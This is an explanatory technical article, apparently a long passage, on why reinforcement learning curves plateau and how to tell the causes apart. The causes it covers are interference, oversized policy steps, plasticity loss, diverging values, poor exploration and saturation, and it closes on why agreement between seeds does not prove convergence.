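Coupling also makes the plateau last. Suppose the agent has mastered context 2 and has to raise J₁ from 0.001 to 0.01. On-policy learning takes about 450 units of time because its rate is roughly 2J₁², while supervised learning takes about 1.2 because its rate is roughly 2J₁. The proof that the supervised version has no plateaus applies to its training objective, log J₁ + log J₂. Its success rate can still flatten briefly when one skill starts far behind.

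The argument extends beyond this bandit to any set of components whose gradients have the form

$$\nabla J_k = f_k(J_k)\,v_k$$

where v_k is a direction and f_k is the strength of the learning signal at the current performance. If the signal is zero when performance is zero, there is a saddle point, and under some smoothness assumptions there are plateaus near it. Negative interference then creates the winner-take-all regions that steer runs towards them. Replacing 10% of the agent's choices with random actions is enough to keep the signal above zero.

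### What the simulations found

Schaul and colleagues measured how often these plateaus occur in runs that start with a combined performance of 0.2 out of 2. About 20% of the on-policy runs crossed a plateau with a slope of 0.00001 or less. In a version without random noise, half of the runs that started at this level hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. Runs that began with similar performance in both contexts usually avoided these plateaus. Using separate networks for the two contexts, a tabular policy, random actions or supervised learning eliminated the problem.

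Deeper or wider networks did not change the results much. Adding actions that were wrong in every context made the task easier, because learning to avoid them in one context also helped in the others.

With eight contexts and eight actions, the agents typically learnt about three contexts before reaching their first plateau. After that, most learning curves looked like staircases, with the agent learning one more context at each step. The time needed to overcome a plateau grew exponentially from one plateau to the next.

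The paper suggests two reasons why the plateaus get longer. First, performance on the contexts that the agent learns last falls while it learns the others, so by the time the agent starts to learn them, it performs much worse on them than it did at the beginning of training. Second, any progress on the eighth context can disturb the seven that the agent has already mastered. The next updates repair those seven, and the agent keeps only the progress that didn't conflict with them. The simulations show that the plateaus get longer, but they do not establish how much each reason contributes.

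### Tests for ray interference

If a researcher knows the components of a task, such as the rooms of a game, the simplest test for ray interference is to track performance on each one separately. If ray interference is present, some components should stall or get worse while others improve, and the stalled ones should start to improve later.

For tasks made up of many separate problems, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) suggests plotting a histogram of the success rates on individual problems at several points in training. In its experiments with language models, training with 8 attempts at each easy problem gradually split the problems into a large group that the model nearly always solved and a smaller group that it almost never solved. Progress was more even with 128 attempts per problem. Uneven progress does not prove interference, because some problems may be harder to learn.

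Schaul and colleagues therefore recommend a second test, training a separate network on each component from the same fixed data. If the stalled component is easy to learn alone, its difficulty cannot explain the stall. Researchers can also compute the cosine between gradients. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this in a toy model with easy and hard prompts and finds negative values, including between prompts that look alike but need different answers.

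Often only the total score is known, so the first step is to look for plateaus in individual runs, because averaging tends to hide them. A researcher can then try to reduce interference by changing the network's size or structure, and reduce coupling by fixing the data distribution or using more off-policy data. If the plateau disappears, ray interference is a likely cause.

These controls can mislead because each changes more than one thing. A larger network has more capacity and may also have less interference. Off-policy data may contain good moves that the agent would never have found, so it could also end a plateau caused by poor exploration. Holding the data distribution fixed helps only if the data cover the weaker skill. The separate-network test is fairest when every network gets the same data and the separate networks have the same total size as the shared network they are compared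 with.

### Does the result carry over to deep agents?

The bandit is a good model of a deep agent if the agent's task has parts that compete, and if an agent that is bad at a part learns little about it. Both conditions seem plausible in games with several rooms or opponents. The coupling between performance and learning may be even stronger in these games, because a deep agent may spend more time where it already earns rewards, while the bandit presents its two contexts equally often. Schaul and colleagues also suspect that bootstrapping adds to the coupling, since values may improve faster where the targets are already accurate.

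But the bandit has negative interference everywhere by construction. In a deep network, learning one part of a task can help with another, as happened between most segments of Pong. The paper says that plateaus don't appear everywhere in deep reinforcement learning, even in complex domains, and that some agents trained on many tasks at once show none. It suggests that positive transfer may outweigh interference in these agents, or that common techniques for stabilising training may happen to reduce the problem. It also notes that an agent with a smooth learning curve may still have learned one task at a time. The theory therefore shows how interference can cause a plateau, but not how many real plateaus it causes.

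Deep networks can also have plateaus without the coupling. In 2014, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, learn a fixed set of examples one component at a time, with plateaus in between. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) restates the result for two-layer networks that start from small weights, which have to escape a saddle point to learn each new component and take longer to learn weaker ones. Spectral gradient descent, which computes the updates differently, avoids the saddle points and learns all the components at once. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have also seen several plateaus in supervised training of ordinary nonlinear networks. The claim that plateaus need both ingredients is therefore a result about the bandit, and a plateau that persists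 on fixed data could still involve competition inside the network.

Plateaus in on-policy agents also have a rival explanation. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a deep network with REINFORCE to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. In a typical training run, the agent at first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Long plateaus separated these stages.

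Elliott and colleagues explain the plateaus as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which prefers a simple policy until it has seen enough data to justify a more complex one. In 25 runs, their estimate of the policy's complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. This increase fits their theory but doesn't exclude ray interference. Tracking success separately for cheese in the corner and cheese elsewhere would help distinguish the two explanations, because under ray interference the second skill should stall or decline while the agent perfects the first.

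### Evidence from language models

Language models trained on maths problems resemble the bandit more than most game-playing agents do. Each problem is a context, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used method called GRPO samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, that problem contributes nothing to the update, so the model gets no learning signal from problems it never solves.

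*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent of the two-context experiment. They trained a model with four billion weights on one easy and one hard problem and tracked its success on each. When the problems were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy one while its success on the hard one stagnated, and it took much longer to solve the hard problem than when trained on it alone. An easy problem related to the hard one did less harm, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped. The main text describes a slight speed-up, while a figure caption describes slower learning than with the hard problem alone.

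The same pattern appeared with 256 hard problems. Adding easy problems sped up early progress on the hard set, measured by the share of hard problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. But this share then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. When the researchers included the opening lines of a correct solution in some copies of the hard problems, the model began to earn rewards on those copies and kept improving on the originals too. This supports the coupling half of the theory, because the hints raised the learning signal above zero. The evidence for the interference half comes from success rates, so the easy problems might instead have slowed progress on the hard ones by making the model's answers less varied.

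A winner-take-all effect can also occur without a plateau in average performance. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) tracked how likely a model remained to produce correct solutions it could already generate before training. This likelihood fell during training, even as average accuracy rose. After about 300 steps, the model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had at the start. The paper attributes the decline to on-policy sampling, which mostly reinforces answers the model already tends to give.

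Other results suggest that interference only partly explains why hard problems stall. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by difficulty and trained a separate model on each group, much like the separate-network test. The models trained only on hard problems still improved very little on them. Removing the easy problems helped slightly on one set of olympiad problems. The share solved within 128 attempts was 68.8% before training, 67.9% after training on everything and 69.9% after training on hard problems alone. The researchers think that the features the model learnt before reinforcement learning suit the easy problems better, so the hard ones would be slow to learn even without competition from the easy ones.

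On-policy data can also reduce conflict between tasks. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) finds less interference in language models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained on fixed examples. It attributes this partly to smaller updates, since the model learns from answers it was already likely to give. For maths, the overall size of the weight change was 0.78 with reinforcement learning and 6.5 with fixed examples. The bandit comparison does not show this effect because it concerns a poor policy learning from scratch.

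Positive transfer can be strong as well. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), training on programming tasks raised a model's success rate from 44% to 74% on the tasks it practised and from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never seen. When learning transfers this well, a weak skill can improve even if the agent gets almost no reward for practising it.

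## What else makes a learning curve flat, and how can the causes be told apart?

Interference is only one reason an agent stops improving. Its policy updates may be too large for the data behind them, its network may have become worse at learning, it may never have come across a better strategy, or its score may already be as high as it can get. The learning curve looks equally flat in each case, so researchers have to change something about the agent and see whether it starts improving again.

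### Policy steps that are too large for the data

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace some of PPO's plateaus to how what they call its outer and inner loops interact. Each round of the outer loop collects a batch of data from parallel copies of the environment and uses it to produce a new policy. Within that round, the inner loop makes a series of passes over the batch, adjusting the weights after each minibatch, a small portion of the batch.

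Beukman and colleagues treat each round of the outer loop as a single step of a noisy optimiser, where the step size is how far the policy moves in that round. The step is noisy because the batch is only a sample, so the change that looks best on it may not be the one that raises the true return most.

They compare PPO with a simple problem in which an optimiser has to bring 50 numbers to zero by following gradients with random noise added. With a constant step size η, it never gets all the way there, because each step removes part of the remaining error and adds new error from the noise. For the amount of noise they used, the average squared distance from the solution settles at

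$$\frac{9\,\eta}{4\,(1-\eta)}$$

A step size of 0.1 leaves the optimiser about 0.5 from the solution, and a step size of 0.01 leaves it about 0.15 away. But the smaller steps take about 34 updates to halve a large initial distance, compared with about three for the larger ones. With a step size of 0.1, averaging each gradient over four times as much data halves the final distance to 0.25 without slowing the approach.

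To see whether PPO behaves the same way, the researchers trained it to move 512 different simulated robot bodies to a goal. They controlled the step size with a variant called PPO-EWMA, which holds the policy close to a moving average of its own earlier versions. The more recent those versions are, the further the policy can move in each round. When the average was too recent, the success rate levelled off early because the agent was jumping around a good policy without settling on it. The gradients stayed large, and the policy kept changing a lot from round to round.

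The researchers then loaded checkpoints from stalled runs and changed only the step size. With smaller steps, the agents began to improve immediately and eventually matched agents that had taken small steps from the start. Switching good agents to large steps made them fall to the lower plateau seen with that setting. The stalled agents could evidently still learn and were still collecting useful experience, or they would not have recovered so easily.

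Interference could also contribute to this result, because smaller steps reduce the side effects of each update on other states, and a larger batch leaves fewer states outside it. The fall after the switch to larger steps fits the definition of forgetting, because further training destroyed performance the agent had already reached.

### Balancing data against policy change

A wider clipping range or more passes over each batch can make PPO's policy steps larger, so either could also bring on a plateau. The clipping range limits the steps only loosely, because PPO stops pushing an action's probability only after it has left the range, and by then Adam's momentum may have carried it well beyond. With many passes over each batch, agents learnt even with a clipping range of zero.

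Beukman and colleagues combine the amount of data and the size of the policy change in the data-to-divergence ratio:

$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\text{steps of experience in the batch}}{\text{KL divergence between the old and new policies}}$$

Suppose 2,048 environments each contribute 256 steps, and the policy then changes by a KL divergence of 0.02. The ratio of steps to policy change is 524,288/0.02, or about 26 million. Doubling the number of environments and halving the policy change would raise it to about 105 million.

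Runs with a low ratio stalled early and gained little from further training, while runs with a high ratio improved so slowly that they ran out of time. The best ratio rose with the length of training, so a setting that performs best in a short comparison may stall in a long run.

Adding parallel environments raises the ratio in two ways. Each round has more data, and the reference policy for clipping is older in terms of total experience, which holds the new policy back. The researchers recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and using more minibatches. They tested this on difficult robot tasks for which an earlier study had used 24,576 environments and minibatches of 98,304 steps. Going back to minibatches of 16,384 steps, with no other change, made PPO perform much better.

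### A million environments

The largest test was in Kinetix, the collection of physics puzzles that Obando-Ceron and colleagues also used. With the standard 2,048 environments, PPO stalled in less than ten billion steps and then began to get worse. With 1,048,576 environments, spread over 128 GPUs, it kept improving for up to a trillion steps and reached a much higher success rate. Each round now contained about 268 million steps, so a trillion steps took only about 3,700 rounds, while the standard setup goes through about 19,000 in its first ten billion steps.

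More environments also bring more variety, because almost every copy runs a different puzzle, but this does not seem to explain the whole gain. Agents with only 8,192 environments also did better and stalled later when PPO-EWMA limited them to smaller steps. Drawing puzzles from a larger pool did not prevent the plateau unless the agents also trained in more environments.

A learning rate five times smaller also avoided the early plateau, but it made training impractically slow. This result makes the loops harder to separate, because a lower learning rate helped in Kinetix, whereas on the robot bodies no learning rate could make up for overly large policy steps. The weight clipping that Obando-Ceron and colleagues used in Kinetix also limits policy steps, so clipping and the extra environments may work partly for the same reason.

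The evidence covers only tasks with dense rewards, where the agent gets frequent feedback and a small change in the policy usually makes a small change in the return. Beukman and colleagues say tasks with rare rewards need further study. If a policy never reaches a reward, a batch a thousand times larger may still contain none. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) argues that noisy gradients are not necessarily the main difficulty, because the shape of the objective can also make a good policy hard to reach.

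### Plasticity loss

A network that has lost plasticity may learn little even from useful data. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow on a repeating cycle of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit. The replay buffer held a million frames, so it contained no examples of a game by the time the agent returned to it.

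An agent that had only forgotten a game would relearn it as well as it had the first time. When Rainbow cycled through five games, it did worse in most of them on later visits and could eventually stop improving at all. On its tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, even though its errors had grown. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights still changed 75% as much.

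The cause was the network's ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights, and fewer than 1% of units in the later layers were still active. Abbas and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with CReLUs, which have one output for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so one of the two is almost always active. The agent then learnt each game at least as well on later visits as on the first. This restored plasticity but did not prevent forgetting, so the agent still had to relearn each game from scratch on every visit.

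Each result averages only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues say the experiments show that agents can fail in this way, not that they always will. Switching between games is also a harsher test than training on a single task. When the researchers switched between versions of the same game, they saw clear plasticity loss in Breakout but not in Freeway, and in only one version of Space Invaders.

### Giving a stalled agent fresh weights

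To test for plasticity loss within a single game, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, add fresh weights to a copy of the agent without changing its behaviour at that moment. They freeze the last two layers of the network, written h_old, and add two identical sets of new layers with random weights. Only one of the new sets learns. The network's output becomes

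$$h_{\text{old}}(x) + h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{frozen copy}}(x)$$

where x is the output of the earlier layers. The two new terms cancel at first, so the agent's values and actions stay the same. The number of trainable weights doesn't change either. If the copy then improves while the original remains stuck, plasticity loss is a likely explanation.

They applied this to Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game, and describe four contrasting cases:

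| Game | Before the injection | Effect of the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Score had stopped rising | Final score doubled |
| Space Invaders | Score was rising more slowly | Faster improvement late in training |
| Assault | Score had stopped rising | No difference |
| Robotank | Score was rising normally | No difference |

The researchers found that Assault changes at around 2,800 points and requires an action that had not mattered before. They attributed that plateau to poor exploration, so the similar learning curves in Phoenix and Assault had different causes.

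Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that plasticity loss is only their best interpretation of the gains, since plasticity itself is hard to measure. Fresh layers may also reduce interference by responding less similarly to different states. The test can still help locate a problem. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it separately to the actor and the critic in two simulated robot tasks where the agent learns from images, and concluded that plasticity loss in the critic was the main cause of slow learning.

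Resetting the whole network is a cruder test because it also erases the policy. *AltNet* reports that scores collapsed after such resets when the agent made only one update per step of experience. Its method lets a freshly reset network learn from another network's experience before acting. A researcher who uses resets as a test needs a similar precaution, or must at least give the agent time to recover. The paper also notes that inactive units, large weights and the other proposed signs of plasticity loss all have counterexamples, so they cannot replace a test.

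### Noise and runaway values

Noise in the environment can make plasticity loss worse. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks and added random noise to the observations or the actions. To measure plasticity, they took a network during training, trained it to match randomly altered versions of its own predictions, and recorded the fraction of the initial error it removed in a fixed number of updates. For example, if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8.

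On average across the tasks, periodic resets helped more as the observations became noisier. On a four-legged running task, most of the agents that failed to learn had also lost nearly all their plasticity, and this combination became more common with more noise. But on a humanoid walking task, many agents failed despite losing only a little plasticity. On the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic, and the more plastic agents scored slightly worse.

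The researchers also tracked the largest value estimates. In the four-legged task with the heaviest observation noise, these estimates grew enormously for ordinary SAC agents, and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable value estimates were the main problem in this case, whereas plasticity loss alone tended to reduce performance gradually. Training towards very large targets can itself damage plasticity, so it makes sense to compare the value estimates with the largest possible return before attributing a plateau to plasticity loss.

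Plasticity fell most sharply early in training. A researcher who finds low plasticity during a late plateau therefore needs to check that the decline did not begin long before the score stopped rising.

### Poor exploration

An agent can't learn from rewards it never finds. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes an example called deep sea. The agent moves down a square grid one row at a time, choosing left or right at each step. The large reward lies in the bottom-right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so the immediate rewards lead the agent away from the best policy. On a grid with 20 rows, random choices reach the large reward about once in a million episodes. Among the agents tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, designed for efficient exploration, scored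 well.

An agent may also explore widely at first but narrow its choices too soon. In tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force at each joint of a robot, a PPO policy usually draws its actions from a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, σ, determines how much the agent explores and often shrinks during training.

This shrinkage affects more than exploration. If the centre of the curve moves by Δμ while σ stays the same, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is

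$$\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Shifting the average action by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 when σ is 1, but 0.5 when σ is 0.1. The policy step is then 100 times larger and, by the measure that Beukman and colleagues use, the agent would need 100 times as much data to support it.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect the same shrinkage to plasticity loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, the size of PPO's gradients grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of its objective in proportion to 1/σ². High curvature means the gradient changes quickly from one point to the next, so a step that was once safe can overshoot. They tested this by resetting σ to its original value every 500 rounds while PPO learnt to control a robot arm. Between resets, the gradients and the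 curvature grew at about the predicted rates.

They then returned to Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant, in a version where the floor's friction changes every 2 million steps. Ordinary PPO collapsed, and its σ shrank. A penalty on large weights had prevented the collapse and kept σ larger. Grieco and colleagues trained PPO without that penalty but made σ follow the same course as in the penalised runs, and it did about as well as PPO with the penalty. On this task, the weight penalty may therefore have helped mainly by maintaining exploration.

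In another experiment, they let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate along with it. The collapse disappeared, but the return levelled off slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. The smaller steps made training stable but did not restore the agent's ability to adapt to new floors.

Grieco and colleagues show that large gradients and high curvature in PPO can come from too little randomness in its actions, even though researchers often read them as signs of a damaged network. They also claim that σ fully explains why several remedies for plasticity loss work, but their evidence doesn't establish this. DQN has no σ, yet its variant Rainbow lost plasticity in experiments by Abbas and colleagues.

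### Real saturation

Sometimes a curve is flat because the agent has reached the best possible score. This is easy to recognise when the maximum is known, as in Pong, where no player can win by more than 21 points. In Kinetix, some of the randomly generated puzzles have no solution, so Beukman and colleagues plotted an approximate ceiling below 100% and compared their agents with that ceiling.

If the highest achievable score is unknown, a researcher has to rule out other explanations before attributing a plateau to saturation. Saturation becomes more likely if smaller update steps, more data, reinitialized weights and more exploration all fail to raise the score, although an untested change might still help. An agent can also reach the limit of what its network or observations allow, even when a better network or more informative observations would allow a higher score.

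### Comparing the policy with its own best experience

Even when the maximum score is unknown, researchers can compare an agent's average episode with its best ones. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, uses this comparison to separate two kinds of failure. If the best episodes are far better than the average, the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn or retain it. If they are hardly better, it may need to explore more.

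In an environment without randomness, the best experience is simply the episode with the highest return, because repeating its actions would give the same result. For other environments, Berseth averages the best 5% of all the agent's episodes, or the best 5% of its recent ones. To compare different games, he divides the gap by the total distance from the untrained policy to the best experience:

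$$\frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{learnt}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{untrained}}}$$

If the untrained policy scores 100, the learnt policy 400 and the best experience 900, the gap is 500/800, or 0.625. A gap of zero would mean the learnt policy matches the best experience.

On difficult games, the policies learnt by DQN and PPO both performed much worse than the best of their recent experience. Across five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, this gap was about 0.68, so the policies had covered only about a third of the distance to that best experience. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average return stayed near zero although the agent regularly produced much better episodes. In HalfCheetah, an easier running task, PPO reached a high return with almost no gap.

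When Berseth added a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, returns rose, but the best episodes improved more than the average, which widened the gap between them. Larger networks also widened the gap in two Atari games and in HalfCheetah. He concludes that deep reinforcement learning often has more trouble learning from good experience than finding it. This agrees with the relaunch experiment, in which Rainbow's buffer already held experience from beyond the point where the agent was stuck.

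However, the size of the gap is easy to overstate because the best 5% of episodes partly reflect luck. If a policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, its best 5% of episodes will average about 162, even if there is nothing more to learn. Berseth avoids this problem by running the MinAtar games without randomness, and the single best episode still scored well above the learnt policy's average. But some of that gap came from the random actions DQN takes to explore. When the agent stopped taking them in MinAtar's Breakout, its score came close to the average of its best 5% of episodes.

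A real gap can mean either that the agent forgot the good behaviour or that it never learnt it reliably. Testing earlier checkpoints over many new episodes can show which. If an old checkpoint averages 900 and the current policy averages 400, the agent has forgotten something. If no checkpoint averages more than 400, the agent scored 900 in some episodes but never learnt to do so reliably.

### A table of causes and tests

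Each test should start from the same stalled checkpoint, alongside an unchanged copy that continues training. Otherwise an improvement that was about to happen anyway could look like an effect of the test.

| Cause of the plateau | Signs in the logs | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Some parts of the task get worse as others improve | Relaunch a copy from the stalled state, or train separate networks for different parts on the same data | The separate networks pass the plateau and a single network of the same total size does not |
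| Policy steps too large | Large gradients and large KL divergence between policies while the score stays flat | Take smaller policy steps, or collect more data per update | Improvement resumes, and going back to the old setting brings back the plateau |
| Plasticity loss | Large errors but shrinking weight changes, with few active units | Inject fresh weights, or reset the network and let it retrain on stored data | Fresh weights learn from data that the old ones could not use |
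| Diverging values | Value estimates above the largest possible return | Stabilise the value network, for example by normalising the signals in each layer | Estimates return to a possible range and the score rises |
| Poor exploration | Best episodes little better than the average, and some actions or areas never tried | Add an exploration bonus or more random actions | New rewards appear in the data, and the average score then rises |
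| Saturation | Score near a known ceiling, and best episodes little better than the average | Try all of the above | None of them raises the score |

Several of these signs fit more than one cause. A large gap between the best and average episodes can come from interference, large policy steps, plasticity loss or luck. A small gap fits both poor exploration and saturation. Large policy changes may mean the steps were too large from the start or that σ has shrunk. Vanishing gradients suggest plasticity loss if the errors are still large, but they are normal in a network that already fits its data. In language models, gradients can also vanish because every sampled answer earned the same reward.

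The tests overlap too, because each can change more than one thing. A relaunched copy also gets extra practice. A reset restores plasticity, but the new network behaves differently and so explores different states. Collecting more data per update reduces noise and may add variety. Using two tests that change different things is therefore more informative than using either alone.

Several causes can also be present at once, because one often produces another. Interference can weaken a skill until the agent collects little data on it, which looks like poor exploration. When σ shrinks, the agent experiments less, its policy steps grow and its gradients become harder to control. Removing one obstacle may then raise the score only until another limits it, as when Berseth's exploration bonus produced better episodes that the agent could not fully learn from.

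For the same reason, a test that has no effect does not always rule out the cause it tests for. Injecting fresh weights made no difference in Assault, but the original network may also have lost plasticity. As long as the agent never tried the action it needed, even a fresh network had no examples of it to learn from.

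## Does agreement between seeds show that training has converged?

Training may not have converged even if five runs with different seeds all level off at about the same score. Researchers often rely on this agreement as a sign of convergence because testing for each cause of a plateau takes extra training.

### The case for trusting agreement

Runs with different seeds start from different weights and collect different experience, so their scores usually differ at first. If the scores later meet, something the runs have in common must have brought them together, most likely the task or the training method. Similarly, marbles released from different points on the rim of a bowl take different paths to the bottom and stay there once they have settled.

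In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, a study of supervised learning, Picard (2021) trained the same small network with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The gap between the best and worst runs narrowed while the average accuracy was still rising. After 25 passes through the training images, the average stopped rising and the gap stopped narrowing. The final accuracies ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%, with a mean of 90.70% and a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points.

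The runs did become more alike as they approached convergence, but the spread would not have shown when they had converged. Picard also trained with 10,000 seeds for half as long. Those runs averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so they agreed almost as closely as the longer runs, even though longer training raised the average by another 0.7 points.

The stable spread between seeds doesn't support Picard's inference that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because the spread would look just as stable if the runs kept changing rank.

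Inferring convergence from agreement between seeds is also most likely to work in supervised learning, because every run trains on the same images with the same labels. In reinforcement learning, a small early difference between runs changes what data each agent collects, which can make the runs differ even more.

There is also a gap in the logic. Write J_i(t) for the score of run i after t steps. Seed spread and further progress are then two different quantities:

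$$\text{seed spread: } J_i(t) - J_k(t) \qquad\qquad \text{further progress: } J_i(t+h) - J_i(t)$$

Agreement between seeds does not by itself show that training has converged, because the runs could all have the same score and still be improving at the same rate. Convergence depends on how each run will change over the next h steps, and the spread between seeds only measures how much the runs differ at one point in training. Agreement is evidence of convergence only to the extent that converged runs agree more often than unconverged ones.

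### Variation between seeds, checkpoints and episodes

A measured score depends on the training seed, the checkpoint tested and the episodes that checkpoint happened to play.

| Variation | What differs | What stays the same | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between seeds | The training run | Method, settings and amount of training | Train several runs and test each over many episodes |
| Between checkpoints | The amount of training | The run | Test successive checkpoints of one run over many episodes |
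| Between episodes | Starting positions and chance events | The weights | Run one checkpoint many times |

Differences between episodes can easily look like differences between seeds. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) used three algorithms to train ten agents with different seeds on each of five Atari games, then ran each agent for 100 episodes. In one case, all ten agents had much the same wide range of scores, so a researcher who ran only a few episodes with each would have seen ten apparently different agents.

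In Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm fell into two clusters, and the average, about 2,425, was one of the rarest scores. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the scores of different agents.

If each agent plays m test episodes, the variance of the measured scores across seeds is roughly

$$s^2_{\text{measured}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{m}$$

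For a parking agent with an 80% success rate, the standard error over 30 episodes was about 7.3 points, a variance of about 53. If the measured standard deviation across a group of such agents is 9 points, the total variance is 81, and differences between seeds account for the remaining 28. The standard deviation of the agents' true success rates is therefore about 5.3 points.

Variation between checkpoints is harder to notice, because papers often give one final score per run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the average learning curve of 50 DQN runs with the curve of the run whose overall performance ranked in the middle. That run fluctuated considerably more than the average. If single runs swing by ten points, runs with similar scores at the final checkpoint could have different scores at the next one.

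What agreement between seeds can show also depends on what the seed controls. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) divided training into four phases and started all runs of each later phase from one shared checkpoint. In those phases, the five seeds changed only how the program sampled data and goals. This allowed a fair comparison of settings, as intended, but agreement between such runs can't show that different starting weights lead to the same result.

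### Agreement without convergence

In MountainCar, a small control task, a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The agent loses one point per step, and episodes are usually cut off after 200 steps. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms and compared each result with the original. The original DQN scored exactly −200 on MountainCar with all ten seeds. The standard deviation was zero because every agent failed to climb out before the cutoff.

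The rewritten algorithm averaged −144.9 with a standard deviation of 29.2, so its runs scored better than the original's but varied more. The pattern was more extreme in a task where a robot arm picks up an object and puts it in the right place. The original SAC averaged 6.8 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The three runs with the rewritten version scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

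The ten identical scores don't even show that the agents had converged on failure. Suppose each agent finds the way out by luck about once in a million steps, and then quickly learns the task. Ten runs of 100,000 steps total a million steps, so there is about a 37% chance that no agent has found the way out. With longer training, every agent would eventually learn the task.

Cutting episodes off at a step limit reduces the variation in scores. In Mountain Car with a 200-step cutoff, an agent that needs 300 steps and one that needs 5,000 both score −200. Patterson and colleagues tested the EQRC algorithm on this task with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With shorter cutoffs, the average score looked better and the runs looked more alike, because the worst episodes no longer counted in full. A maximum score can reduce differences between runs in the same way.

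A small sample can also miss real variation. On PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly. Ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and three runs would include none about 86% of the time. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs captured the variation in this example accurately. Even so, 20 runs would include no failure about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

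### Convergence without agreement

Converged runs can also disagree. For example, an agent might have two buttons, one that always gives 1 point and one that always gives 2. It always presses the button it values more, and it updates a button's value only when it presses that button. The starting values are random numbers below zero, so pressing the button that starts higher raises its value, and the agent never tries the other. About half the seeds settle on 1 point per press and half on 2. Every run has converged, because further training doesn't change which button it presses, but the average across runs is about 1.5 points per press, which no single run scores.

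Deep agents can produce a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained PPO agents to solve equations one algebraic step at a time. On the larger of two benchmarks, with 10,000 training equations, each run solved either 27% to 91% of the test equations or no more than 10%. With the standard method, three of five runs learnt the task and two stalled.

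At least 85% of the equations that the stalled runs solved in training came from a single class, the easiest to learn. The runs solved almost none that needed a change of variables, a substitution that turns an equation into a simpler one. O'Keeffe looked for inactive units, a common sign of plasticity loss, and found none in either group.

Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Mountain Car 1,000 times, allowing episodes longer than 200 steps. After 100,000 training steps, most runs scored about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250. The average was about −425, so roughly one run in eight was in the better group if scores clustered tightly around those two values. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports two clusters for DQN on Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. About 70% of 250 runs averaged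 around 20 points over all of training, and about 30% averaged around 250.

These experiments all stopped after a fixed amount of training, so they don't prove that the method has two end points. If every run eventually jumps from a low score to a high one, but at a different time, some will have jumped by the time training stops and others won't, which also produces two peaks. Only training the low-scoring runs for longer can show which explanation is right.

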